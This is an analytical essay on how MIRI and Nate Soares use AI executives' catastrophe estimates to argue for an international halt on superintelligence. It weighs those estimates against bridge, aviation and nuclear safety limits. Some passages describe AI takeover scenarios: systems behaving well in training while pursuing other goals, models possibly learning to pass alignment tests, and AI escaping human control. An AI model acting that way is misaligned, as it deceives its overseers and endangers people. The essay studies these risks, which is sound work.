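# How Nate Soares and MIRI use AI company leaders' own risk estimates to argue for government intervention

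## What AI company leaders have said, and what MIRI concludes from it

Several heads of leading AI companies have said publicly that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe for humanity, and some have estimated the probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, treats these statements as admissions, whether or not they include a number. It argues that the statements alone give governments reason to intervene. It calls for a legally enforced international halt to development toward superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at all mental tasks, including science, strategy and persuasion.

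Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its president, Nate Soares, is a former Google engineer who joined in 2014. Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a general audience in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, they argue that a superintelligence built with today's methods would acquire goals its makers never intended and would almost certainly end human life.

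### Why an alignment institute turned to politics

According to MIRI's early 2024 strategy update, its founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. It worked on the theoretical foundations of rational agency from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy program from 2017. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the 2017 program had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it at the center of their work.

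Two developments then changed MIRI's plan in 2023. It grew less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and politicians also took human extinction from AI more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that year, Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their p(doom), their subjective probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. MIRI had long thought an enforceable international agreement so hard to obtain that a technical solution was likelier. It now considered an agreement the likelier of the two, but still called policy work "very unlikely to save us".

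The 2024 update ranked policy first among three objectives. The policy goal was to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until scientific understanding of it has changed drastically. Communication would support that goal, and research would continue at lower priority. One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. She expected more from influencing decision makers inside the AI companies, and from technical work on safety standards, than from any substantial regulation within one to three years.

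In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI shortened the objective to "Shut it Down". It believes that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable general systems, would prevent the destruction of humanity. As a smaller request, it asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects if they later decide to. MIRI wrote in both documents that never building such systems would be a tragedy, and that it wants them built once people know how to do so safely. In the strategy, it also announced a short popular book and a detailed online reference to accompany it. The argument from the leaders' own estimates appears in that reference.

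### The admissions

The wording in the table follows a dated list of statements about AI risk by people in the industry, kept by the campaign group ControlAI. The exact question Shane Legg was answering comes from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page in the online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book.

| Speaker | Date | Words | Event meant | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | June 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction as a result of "badly done AI" | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
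| Sam Altman, soon to co-found OpenAI | July 2015 | "AI will probably, most likely, lead to the end of the world" | Undefined | None |
| Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI | January 2023 | "lights out for all of us" | The "bad case" for AI, with no probability | None |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with hundreds of others | May 2023 | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | Human extinction, with no probability | None |
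| Dario Amodei, CEO of Anthropic | October 2023 | "somewhere between 10 per cent and 25 per cent" | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None |
| Elon Musk, CEO of xAI | March 2025 | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | "killer robots annihilating humanity", in Senator Ted Cruz's question | "5 to 10 years" |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | "there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | Undefined | None |

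In 2026 the same men kept warning about AI, mostly without new figures. Amodei wrote in January that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. Musk said in February that it would be foolish to assume humans could keep control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves. Altman became more guarded about numbers. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that he said in July that AI probably would not kill everyone, though he did not rule it out. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026), an interviewer asked him in September about a 10 percent chance of extinction by the end of the decade. He called such a risk "unacceptable" and said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate.

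Taken literally, Altman's July 2026 answer reverses his 2015 remark, but that remark was at least half a joke, so it is weak evidence of what he thought the odds were. He went on to promise "great companies" in the meantime, as Afifi-Sabet (2026) also recalls in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*.

In October 2026, Anthropic listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers of its technology in its share prospectus, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies have good reason to disclose too much in a prospectus, since disclosed risks are harder to sue over. Anthropic's statement therefore acknowledges that the risk exists without committing the company to any estimate of its size.

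### What the numbers measure

Campaigners and journalists repeat Amodei's figures more than any others, and often change their meaning. His 2023 range covered something going badly wrong for civilization, which could include a permanent dictatorship or a collapse that billions survive. Nolan gives the same range as "the probability that AI destroys humanity". Axios' *Amodei on AI* records the exchange that produced the 2025 figure. Asked for his p(doom), Amodei said he hated the term, then gave 25 percent to things going really badly and 75 percent to things going "really, really well". The two add up to 100 and leave no room for a middling future, so he was probably dividing the possibilities roughly into good and bad. When the interviewer in Bloomberg Originals' 2026 film *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* described his range as the chance of "civilizational collapse", a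 stronger reading than his own, he answered without correcting her.

Two estimates by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, show how much the choice of event matters. According to the book's supplement, in 2023 he put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 percent, and the chance that humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future in the same period at 46 percent. If the same proportion of Amodei's catastrophes killed most humans, his 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe would imply about a 4 to 11 percent chance of most humans dying. Nobody knows whether the proportion is the same, so the calculation only illustrates how much a headline can differ from the statement it reports.

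The estimates also cover different periods. Musk was speaking about the next five to ten years, and Legg about the first year after human-level AI is developed. Amodei did not specify a period.

Soares and Yudkowsky raise a further difficulty in the supplement: a single p(doom) mixes a forecast about the technology with a forecast about how society will respond. Suppose governments stop the race with probability *h*. Write *s* for the risk if they do and *r* for the risk if the race goes on. A person's overall figure is then

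p = h·s + (1 − h)·r.

Someone who estimates the risk at 25 percent, gives even odds that governments will step in, and thinks that stepping in would remove the danger must put *r* at 50 percent. The decision whether to intervene depends on *r* and *s*, and none of the leaders in the table has given them separately.

Some commentators dismiss the admissions as a way to advertise a powerful product or invite rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders were saying the same things before they had AI companies. This is true of Altman, who in February 2015 called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and of Musk, who spoke in similar terms in 2014. Legg, however, already had DeepMind when he gave his range. Alexander's better evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580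 researchers, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, though this question also combined two outcomes in one figure.

### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the case from the admissions to a halt runs as follows.

1. The people building advanced AI put the chance of catastrophe in double digits. *This rests on the admissions.*
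2. No one may impose such a risk on others without their consent. *This is a moral premise, and rests on neither the admissions nor MIRI's view of alignment.*
3. Companies in a race will not stop by themselves. *This rests largely on what the leaders say about competition.*
4. Governments must therefore intervene. *This follows from the first three.*
5. Only an international halt is enough. *This rests on MIRI's own view of alignment.*

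The opening premise is true of Amodei and Musk. Legg's range starts below ten percent, and Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement without giving a figure. "The builders" is therefore a broad term for two chief executives, though the survey results partly justify it.

In the supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky leave the point about consent implicit and argue from the size of the risk. They write that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify closing the whole field at once. Altman has granted something close to the moral premise, telling Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity is acceptable. Even so, the premise requires consent, which governments usually give or refuse on the public's behalf. The premise supports a public decision but doesn't settle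 what that decision should be. A government might refuse, or it might accept some risk in return for cures and growth, on conditions it sets.

The leaders themselves supply most of the evidence on competition. In the Bloomberg film, Amodei attributed his 10 to 25 percent estimate to the existence of many countries and many companies, with others ready to replace any that drop out. In September 2026 he proposed, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the industry slow the growth of AI capabilities. His follow-up essay made a first concrete offer: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes this offer with dismay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Altman, by contrast, told Shontell that he would defy his investors if he had to pause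 or stop, and hinted at a pact among the companies. His promise is weak evidence against the incentives Amodei describes, because he would judge for himself when the conditions for stopping were met, but it does show that the leaders dispute the prediction that they "will not stop".

The company leaders dispute the call for intervention much less. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported an appeal for governments to set up a coordinated framework for slowing AI. Amodei also wants mandatory testing of models before release.

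The disagreement is over the last step of the argument, from the leaders' admissions of risk to a halt, which the admissions alone do not support. If alignment is difficult but manageable, then testing, licensing and a slower pace could greatly reduce a 25 percent risk, and a halt would be one option among several. MIRI denies that alignment is manageable at present. *The Problem* (2024) states that with anything like current methods "the expected outcome is human extinction", and on that view lighter rules look useless because they would not change the outcome. The case for intervention depends heavily on this premise. In the discussion under the 2024 update, a commenter defending MIRI's message wrote that without the premise that alignment will not be solved in time, he or she would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". Amodei, who gave the 25 percent estimate, rejects MIRI's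 conclusion. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complained that some voices had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

### Arguing from what the other side concedes

MIRI thinks the leaders' figures are far too low. Soares has called odds as high as 25 percent "wildly optimistic", according to Briefly's *Is humanity on a collision course with AI?*. When a podcast host asked him in October 2026 whether there was a better-than-even chance humans would be gone in ten years, he answered, "More than 50% that we don’t have a decade". In the September 2026 essay *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, he described the view that rushing to superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent chance of extinction as a "slightly weaker version" of his own.

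Soares can argue from Amodei's 25 percent estimate without believing it, because Amodei has already granted it. If the true risk is higher, the case for intervention becomes stronger. If it is somewhat lower, the case still holds as long as the risk exceeds what a society will tolerate. To avoid the conclusion that governments should step in, Amodei would have to withdraw the number or reject the moral premise. In the supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that anyone's p(doom) is close to reality, but they still ask readers to treat the numbers as reports of an emergency from across the field.

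That request goes beyond the concession, though. A concession commits only the person who made it, and MIRI most wants to persuade legislators, who have conceded nothing. They need some reason to think the risk is real, so for them the admissions have to serve as expert testimony, and it matters how the experts arrived at their numbers. Legg said in 2011 that he did not think anybody had a good estimate, and Altman said much the same fifteen years later. A legislator could reasonably act on that ignorance, because the technology might kill everyone. But it supports the claim that no one can rule this out much better than it supports an estimate of 10 or 25 percent.

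Citing company leaders' estimates also fits awkwardly with MIRI's plan for getting laws passed. In its communications strategy, MIRI predicted that policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman systems "will kill everyone, including their children". A senator persuaded by Amodei's 25 percent estimate believes something much milder, and may well vote for mandatory testing instead of the stronger laws MIRI wants.

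## The book's comparison with bridge engineering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Soares and Yudkowsky argue mainly from how companies make AI systems. Soares gave a short version of the argument on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Companies grow these systems rather than craft them, by combining huge amounts of data and computing power, and nobody understands in detail what comes out. A system can therefore behave well in training while pursuing something that only coincides with good behavior there. Soares compares this to human evolution. A liking for sweet and fatty food kept people healthy in the environment where they evolved, until they invented junk food. He expects AI systems' goals to diverge from good behavior in a similar way once the systems are smart enough to create new options for themselves. A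 superintelligence that did not care about people would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people would die as a side effect.

The book made the *New York Times* best-seller list, and reviewers disagreed sharply about it. Tom Whipple of *The Times* found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Gary Marcus wrote in *The Times Literary Supplement* that things were worrying, though much less so than Soares and Yudkowsky suggest. Adam Becker, in *The Atlantic*, denied that they had made a scientific case. Readers who side with Marcus or Becker may still wonder why people who build the technology rate the danger so high. The executives' estimates therefore give Soares and Yudkowsky a second argument that does not depend on the comparison with evolution.

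### The passage on AI executives

They make this second argument in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, the online supplement to chapter 12 of *If Anyone Builds It*. The printed chapter has a parable about Thomas Midgley, Jr., an engineer who poisoned himself with the same lead he insisted was safe. In the supplement, they ask why anyone would build a machine that would kill its builders too. They answer partly that inventors have often harmed themselves, as when an experimental engine killed the rocket pioneer Max Valier in 1930. Competition also plays a part. Musk said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realized it would happen with or without him, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator.

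Midgley, however, had persuaded himself that lead was safe. Amodei says openly that his technology may not be, so the authors suggest a different explanation for his conduct, which is that AI researchers have become used to danger. They quote his remark that a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe leaves a 75 to 90 percent chance that "everything goes fine". They call this scope neglect, the tendency to react to an enormous harm much as one would to a small one. They cite anesthetists as a precedent, who for more than two decades accepted a death rate over a hundred times today's because it looked low compared with other medical risks.

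Bridges are their measure of how abnormal this is. Structural engineers, they write, generally aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. If anyone forecast a 10 to 25 percent chance that a bridge would kill even one person, governments would close it immediately. Dividing Amodei's figures by the bridge target gives

0.10 / 0.00001 = 10,000 and 0.25 / 0.00001 = 25,000.

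His estimate is 10,000 to 25,000 times the risk that bridge engineers aim for.

### Checking the bridge figure

Engineers express such targets as a reliability index, β. It measures how far a structure's average strength exceeds the average load on it, in units of the combined uncertainty about the two. The probability of failure is P = Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a higher β means a safer structure. *Safety philosophy for existing structures and partial factors for traffic loads* (Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder, 2010) gives the European target for major new bridges as β = 4.3, or about a 1 in 117,000 chance of failure over the design life, which is usually 50 years for buildings and 100 for bridges. The supplement's figure is therefore sound for a major new bridge in Europe.

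The American target, which looks looser, is for the failure of a single structural member. AASHTO (2010), the association of state highway officials behind the national bridge code, puts it at β = 3.5, or 2 in 10,000 over 75 years. In the ASPIRE magazine column *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), Dennis Mertz explains that when one girder weakens, its neighbors usually take up the load, so the bridge is much safer than any one part. He adds that some short-span bridges have member failure rates as high as 6 in 100, and that engineers do not regard them as unsafe.

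The claim about closing a dangerous bridge also holds, and at risks far below 10 percent. Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder report that a Dutch highway bridge is unfit for use once its reliability index (β) falls below 3.3, a failure probability of about 1 in 2,000. The authorities must then immediately give notice that the bridge has to close.

| Standard | Chance of failure | Period | How many times larger 10 to 25 percent is |
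|---|---|---|---|
| Major new bridge, Europe | About 1 in 100,000 | Design life | 10,000 to 25,000 |
| One member of a new bridge, United States | 2 in 10,000 | 75 years | 500 to 1,250 |
| Existing highway bridge that must close, Netherlands | About 1 in 2,000 | At least 15 years | 200 to 500 |

The Dutch closure rule suits the book's purpose better than the design target it uses. Engineers aim for a design target while safety is still cheap to add, and missing it does not mean that anyone must act. A government has to decide when to stop something already under way, and Amodei's estimate is hundreds of times higher than the closure rule allows.

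### What the ratio leaves out

In one respect, the comparison greatly understates the book's case, because a ratio of probabilities leaves out how many people would die. Suppose that a bridge collapse kills 50 people and that the catastrophe Amodei describes kills only one million. Using his lower risk estimate, the expected number of deaths is 0.0005 for the bridge and 100,000 for AI, a ratio of 200 million.

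The comparison also overstates the case because a country has many bridges. If it built 100,000 of them to the European target, it should expect about one to fail during their design life. Societies therefore tolerate a much higher risk that some bridge will fail than the 1 in 100,000 they allow for each. The ratio also leaves out benefits. Amodei thinks that halting AI would deprive the world of enormous gains in health and wealth, far more than a town loses by closing a bridge.

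The two estimates may also cover different periods, since the bridge figure is for fifty years and Amodei gave no period for his. If he meant fifty years, the ratio doesn't change, but if he meant ten, the yearly risk would be 50,000 to 125,000 times that of the bridge.

The reasoning behind the Dutch rules allows a comparison in matching units. Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder explain that cost can justify a lower standard for an old bridge than for a new one, but only down to a floor set by human safety. A Dutch person's chance of dying in an accident is about 1 in 10,000 a year, and the rules limit the chance of dying in a structural failure to around a tenth of that, or 1 in 100,000. Musk's estimate concerned everyone's death within five to ten years, so it can also be expressed as an annual risk per person. A 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1 percent a year, and 20 percent over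 five years is about 4 percent. Those figures are roughly 1,000 to 4,000 times the Dutch limit. This gap is smaller than the one in the supplement, but it compares annual risks of death on both sides, and it uses a limit that engineers keep to even when a lower standard would save money.

The remaining difference is that engineers calculate their probabilities, while executives guess. This difference is less clear-cut than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest when they write that structural engineers rely on "precise calculations and measurements". According to the *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024) of Caltrans, California's transportation department, the writers of the American code analyzed about 200 existing bridges, found that a β of 3.5 was typical, and adopted it as the target. Mertz calls the resulting level of safety "still relatively subjective". But the engineers could analyze bridges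 that had stood for decades, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence that executives could study.

### Are the numbers only guesses?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone offering such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes the remark alongside estimates that run up to 99.99 percent. The former head of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence estimated the risk at between 10 and 90 percent. If Hinton is right, any ratio of AI risk to the risk of a bridge collapsing is also a wild guess.

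The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this worry to government policy in a 2024 essay, Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by pointing to similar past events, as a car insurer does, or by using a reliable model of the process, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Human extinction from AI has no such precedents, and nobody has a reliable model of it. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which varies enormously. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

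A good track record would not settle who is right, because it shows little about how someone handles rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1 percent. The second is wrong only on events less likely than that, and by at most 1 percentage point, so their scores barely differ. Telling them apart with a standard scoring rule would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts.

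This part of their case is weaker against the executives. By their formula, the number of forecasts needed to detect exaggeration grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the lowest probability a forecaster will report. Someone who never went below 10 percent would need to make around ten thousand forecasts, and someone who never went below 25 percent would need a few hundred. Exaggeration that large would show up in an ordinary forecasting career. But the executives have no such career to examine, and skill at predicting elections might not carry over to superintelligence.

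Soares and Yudkowsky answer the objection in a footnote to the If Anyone Builds It supplement. They say that an unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high, and that it is alarming in itself if researchers keep building more capable systems with only hunches about the danger. The first point is correct, but it gives no reason to start from 10 percent rather than 0.1 percent. The second is much stronger. An engineer who proposed an entirely new kind of bridge and could not say how likely it was to fall would not get permission to build it, even if critics could not calculate the risk either.

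Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put the burden on those who want restrictions to justify their estimates, because in their view a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Most of the dispute stems from this disagreement about the burden of proof, which better forecasting would not resolve. Their own position can also be called overconfident. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which, as a reader commented under the essay, is itself a forecast about an event without precedent. Their objection does succeed against the arithmetic, since 10,000 to 25,000 should not be quoted as a measurement, but it does not answer the complaint that the builders cannot show the risk is low.

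### Are the warnings marketing?

Another objection concerns the executives' motives. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI executives talk up future catastrophes to draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to suggest that only they can control what they have made. It contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm. Kayser-Bril notes that Musk and others called for a moratorium in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of the executives who signed the call went on to pause. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and, moments later, praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

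The sequence fits his theory, but it fits sincere alarm equally well, since an executive who fears both the technology and losing to rivals might sign a call for everyone to stop and then keep developing it. The journalist Garrison Lovely tested the theory in a 2024 issue of The Obsolete Newsletter by looking at what other technology executives said. If fear of extinction were good for business, the largest firms should have been spreading it. He found that Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech company to say explicitly that AI could pose an extinction threat. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. Altman and Amodei also sounded more cheerful as their companies grew, though they should have warned more loudly if the warnings were working as marketing.

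Large firms no longer play down every catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that in 2026 the AI chiefs of Microsoft and Meta joined Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in an open letter that warned AI could help someone make a biological weapon and called for more safeguards. Lovely's finding may still hold for the danger that most worries MIRI, loss of control over a machine, because the letter concerned misuse by people.

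The other standard reply is that the fears are older than the companies, but this applies only to Altman's and Musk's early warnings, not to any of the numerical estimates. A commenter under Lovely's article pointed out that Altman's record is what one would expect of someone who used the danger to raise money for OpenAI and stopped talking about it when safety began to cost him profits. Soares and Yudkowsky partly agree, as they suspect that around 2015 some executives attracted tens of millions of dollars by telling worried donors that AI could end the world.

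Marketing therefore plausibly explains some of the warnings, and perhaps their timing. It is a weak general explanation because it does not account well for the companies that stayed silent or softened their message. An employee at one leading AI company, who had discussed the subject privately with the people involved, told Lovely that the concern was usually genuine.

### Do the leaders believe what they say?

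Soares and Yudkowsky raise the third difficulty themselves. They suspect that many executives "don't really quite believe what they're saying", at least not in the way a person believes in checking for traffic before crossing a road. Their main example is Altman's 2015 joke about the end of the world and the great companies to come before it. They say the joke has a "missing mood", a phrase from the economist Bryan Caplan, because it contains no grief, horror or urge to prevent the disaster. They guess that such remarks let a speaker sound visionary to people who take the danger seriously and relaxed to everyone else.

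If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that executives offer these numbers to make an impression, the admissions are worth much less as testimony. An expert's estimate is useful to a legislator because it summarizes what the expert knows and expects. A number offered for effect doesn't do that, and it could be too high or too low. Yudkowsky and Soares think the figures are too low. They compare Amodei's kind of estimate to that of a first-time bridge contractor who admits to a 20 percent chance of problems because he can't deny the risk and doesn't want to worry the client. An outsider could just as well conclude that executives who spend their days building the technology privately put the danger close to zero.

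The suspicion also weakens the comparison with bridge engineering, which is forceful because it depicts people who expect a one in four chance of catastrophe and go ahead regardless. If they do not really expect it, they are talking loosely about a risk they have never properly considered, rather than knowingly accepting one that would horrify a structural engineer. That is also a serious failing in someone who builds dangerous things, but a different one, and the remedy is to have somebody competent assess the risk.

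The statements still count as concessions, though. A contractor who tells an inspector that his bridge has a 25 percent chance of collapsing cannot keep it open by saying that he never felt the risk deeply. The same applies to Amodei, who gave the 25 percent figure again in 2025, two years after his first estimate.

### The case without the admissions

A legislator who distrusts the executives can consult specialists with less financial interest in AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, only nine of whom said they worked for a frontier AI company. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. In each round after the first, participants saw the others' anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. For each of 24 risks within their expertise,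 they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the period to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

On average, participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems had the highest estimate, at 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4. This fell to 12 percent when participants assumed practical, cost-effective countermeasures. The risk closest to MIRI's concern, that AI systems pursue goals in conflict with human ones, fell from about 17 percent to 9. No risk fell below 5 percent. The researchers say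 that many risk management frameworks would class a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable", which would probably trigger mandatory countermeasures.

These numbers are similar to Amodei's, but they are for much milder events. A financial loss of $100 billion with no deaths would count, which helps to explain why environmental harm and unemployment also scored above 10 percent even with countermeasures. The risks overlap, so their probabilities can't be added together. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that subject experts tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than trained forecasters do. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore such surveys altogether, because averaging many guesses does not remove a bias that the guessers share. The survey is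 fairly good evidence that commercial motives don't explain the high estimates, but it does little to show that the estimates are more than guesswork.

Some estimates for much worse events are much lower. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The best known tournament took place in 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI. Even the lowest estimate is ten times the European target for a new bridge. The highest is 350 times that target and is the only one that would be enough to close a Dutch highway bridge.

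## Whether other industries may judge their own risks

Shortly before its AI Safety Summit in 2023, the British government asked seven AI companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas. Soares reviewed six of the replies that October in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. He ranked Anthropic's policy first and Meta's last, but gave all six an F. He thought most of the government's questions were fine but that "independent risk assessments" were glaringly missing.

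### Actuaries and a premium

Soares proposed that a panel of independent actuaries, the specialists who price risk for insurers, estimate the danger from each major company separately from the value of what it might produce. Governments would then not "have to just take their word for it" when every company called itself careful. His colleague Matthew Gray, who had read the companies' policies more closely, found little in them to judge. One company offered at most $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another offered $20,000, and he could not tell whether the difference mattered.

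The panel's estimate would help governments decide whether a company may continue. Soares also described a theoretically purer version, in which the estimate sets an insurance premium that the company pays immediately to everyone it puts at risk. Ordinary liability law makes a company pay only after it has done harm, so it is useless if the harm kills everyone who could claim.

He did not put a price on the premium, but a rough calculation is easy. US agencies use a "value of a statistical life" to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, and the Department of Transportation puts it at $13.7 million in 2024 prices. For a 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people, the premium is

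0.10 × 8,000,000,000 × $13.7 million ≈ $11 quadrillion.

World output in 2024 was about $110 trillion, so the company would owe roughly a hundred years of it, or $1.37 million to each person alive. An American figure is too high for a world with much lower average incomes. Scaling it down in proportion to income gives about $2.2 million per life and lowers the premium to around 16 years of world output. But economists derive these values from choices about very small risks, such as how much extra pay workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. Most people would want far more than a hundred thousand times as much money to accept a 10 percent chance of death instead of one in a million.

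At the American value, a company with $100 billion could cover a risk of about 1 in 1.1 million.

Soares added in a footnote that the company should also set money aside for possible future people, since those alive today might otherwise sell off the future cheaply. Even then, the premium is a weaker requirement than the moral premise that nobody may impose such a risk without consent, because it compensates people who would have refused the risk without letting them refuse it.

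The harder problem is that actuaries have no data to work from. The researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside evaluators face a related problem, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Soares left alignment research off his list of government priorities in 2023 because he similarly doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether the research was making progress. A panel of actuaries would need to be able to tell this before it could put a low number on a company's risk. Without that ability, it could still report that nobody had shown the risk to be low.

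### Limits on risk in other industries

In the book's supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky say that governments would close a bridge if its odds of killing someone matched Amodei's estimate, and in the 2023 response Soares says that governments should not rely on companies' assurances. Both statements are narrower than a claim readers might draw from the proposal, that no other industry may judge risks of this size for itself. That claim also combines two others, that other industries may not run risks this large and that they may not assess their own risks.

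Official limits strongly support the first. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its advisory circular on aircraft systems, asks that any single failure capable of destroying an airliner have a probability of about 1 in a billion per flight hour. Regulators reached this figure by allowing about 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all such failures together and assuming that an aircraft has about a hundred potential failures of this kind. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would then have about a 3 in 10,000 chance a year of being lost to a system failure.

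Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbor's risk of accidental death. The commission's staff translate this into about 1 in 2 million a year, and use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for severe damage to the reactor core. Britain's Health and Safety Executive covers industrial hazards more generally in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public. The limit for an accident that kills at least 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year.

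The table compares these figures with Musk's estimate, which works out at about 1 to 4 percent a year.

| Event | Official figure | Unit | How many times larger 1 to 4 percent a year is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of an airliner through any system failure | About 1 in 10 million | Flight hour | 33 to 133, at 3,000 hours a year |
| Severe damage to a US reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year | 100 to 400 |
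| Prompt death of a person living near a US reactor | About 1 in 2 million | Year | 20,000 to 80,000 |
| Death of a member of the British public from an industrial hazard | 1 in 10,000 | Year | 100 to 400 |
| British industrial accident killing at least 50 people | 1 in 5,000 | Year | 50 to 200 |

The American nuclear figures are goals that guide regulators, while the British figures are limits above which a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits. Musk's estimate is far higher than all of these figures, even though most of them concern the death of one person or the loss of one machine.

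The result depends on accepting an estimate of that size. The specialist forecasters' median of 0.38 percent by 2100, spread evenly over 78 years, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or half the British limit for an individual. British law would still require the operator to reduce such a risk until further reductions cost grossly more than they were worth. But a government that accepted the forecasters' estimate could not claim that the risk to each person was higher than any it allows elsewhere.

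### Industries that assess themselves

The second claim is false as it stands. US law lets the FAA delegate much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's own employees, and Boeing's employees did much of it for the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new flight control system, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. Four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020 but kept the system.

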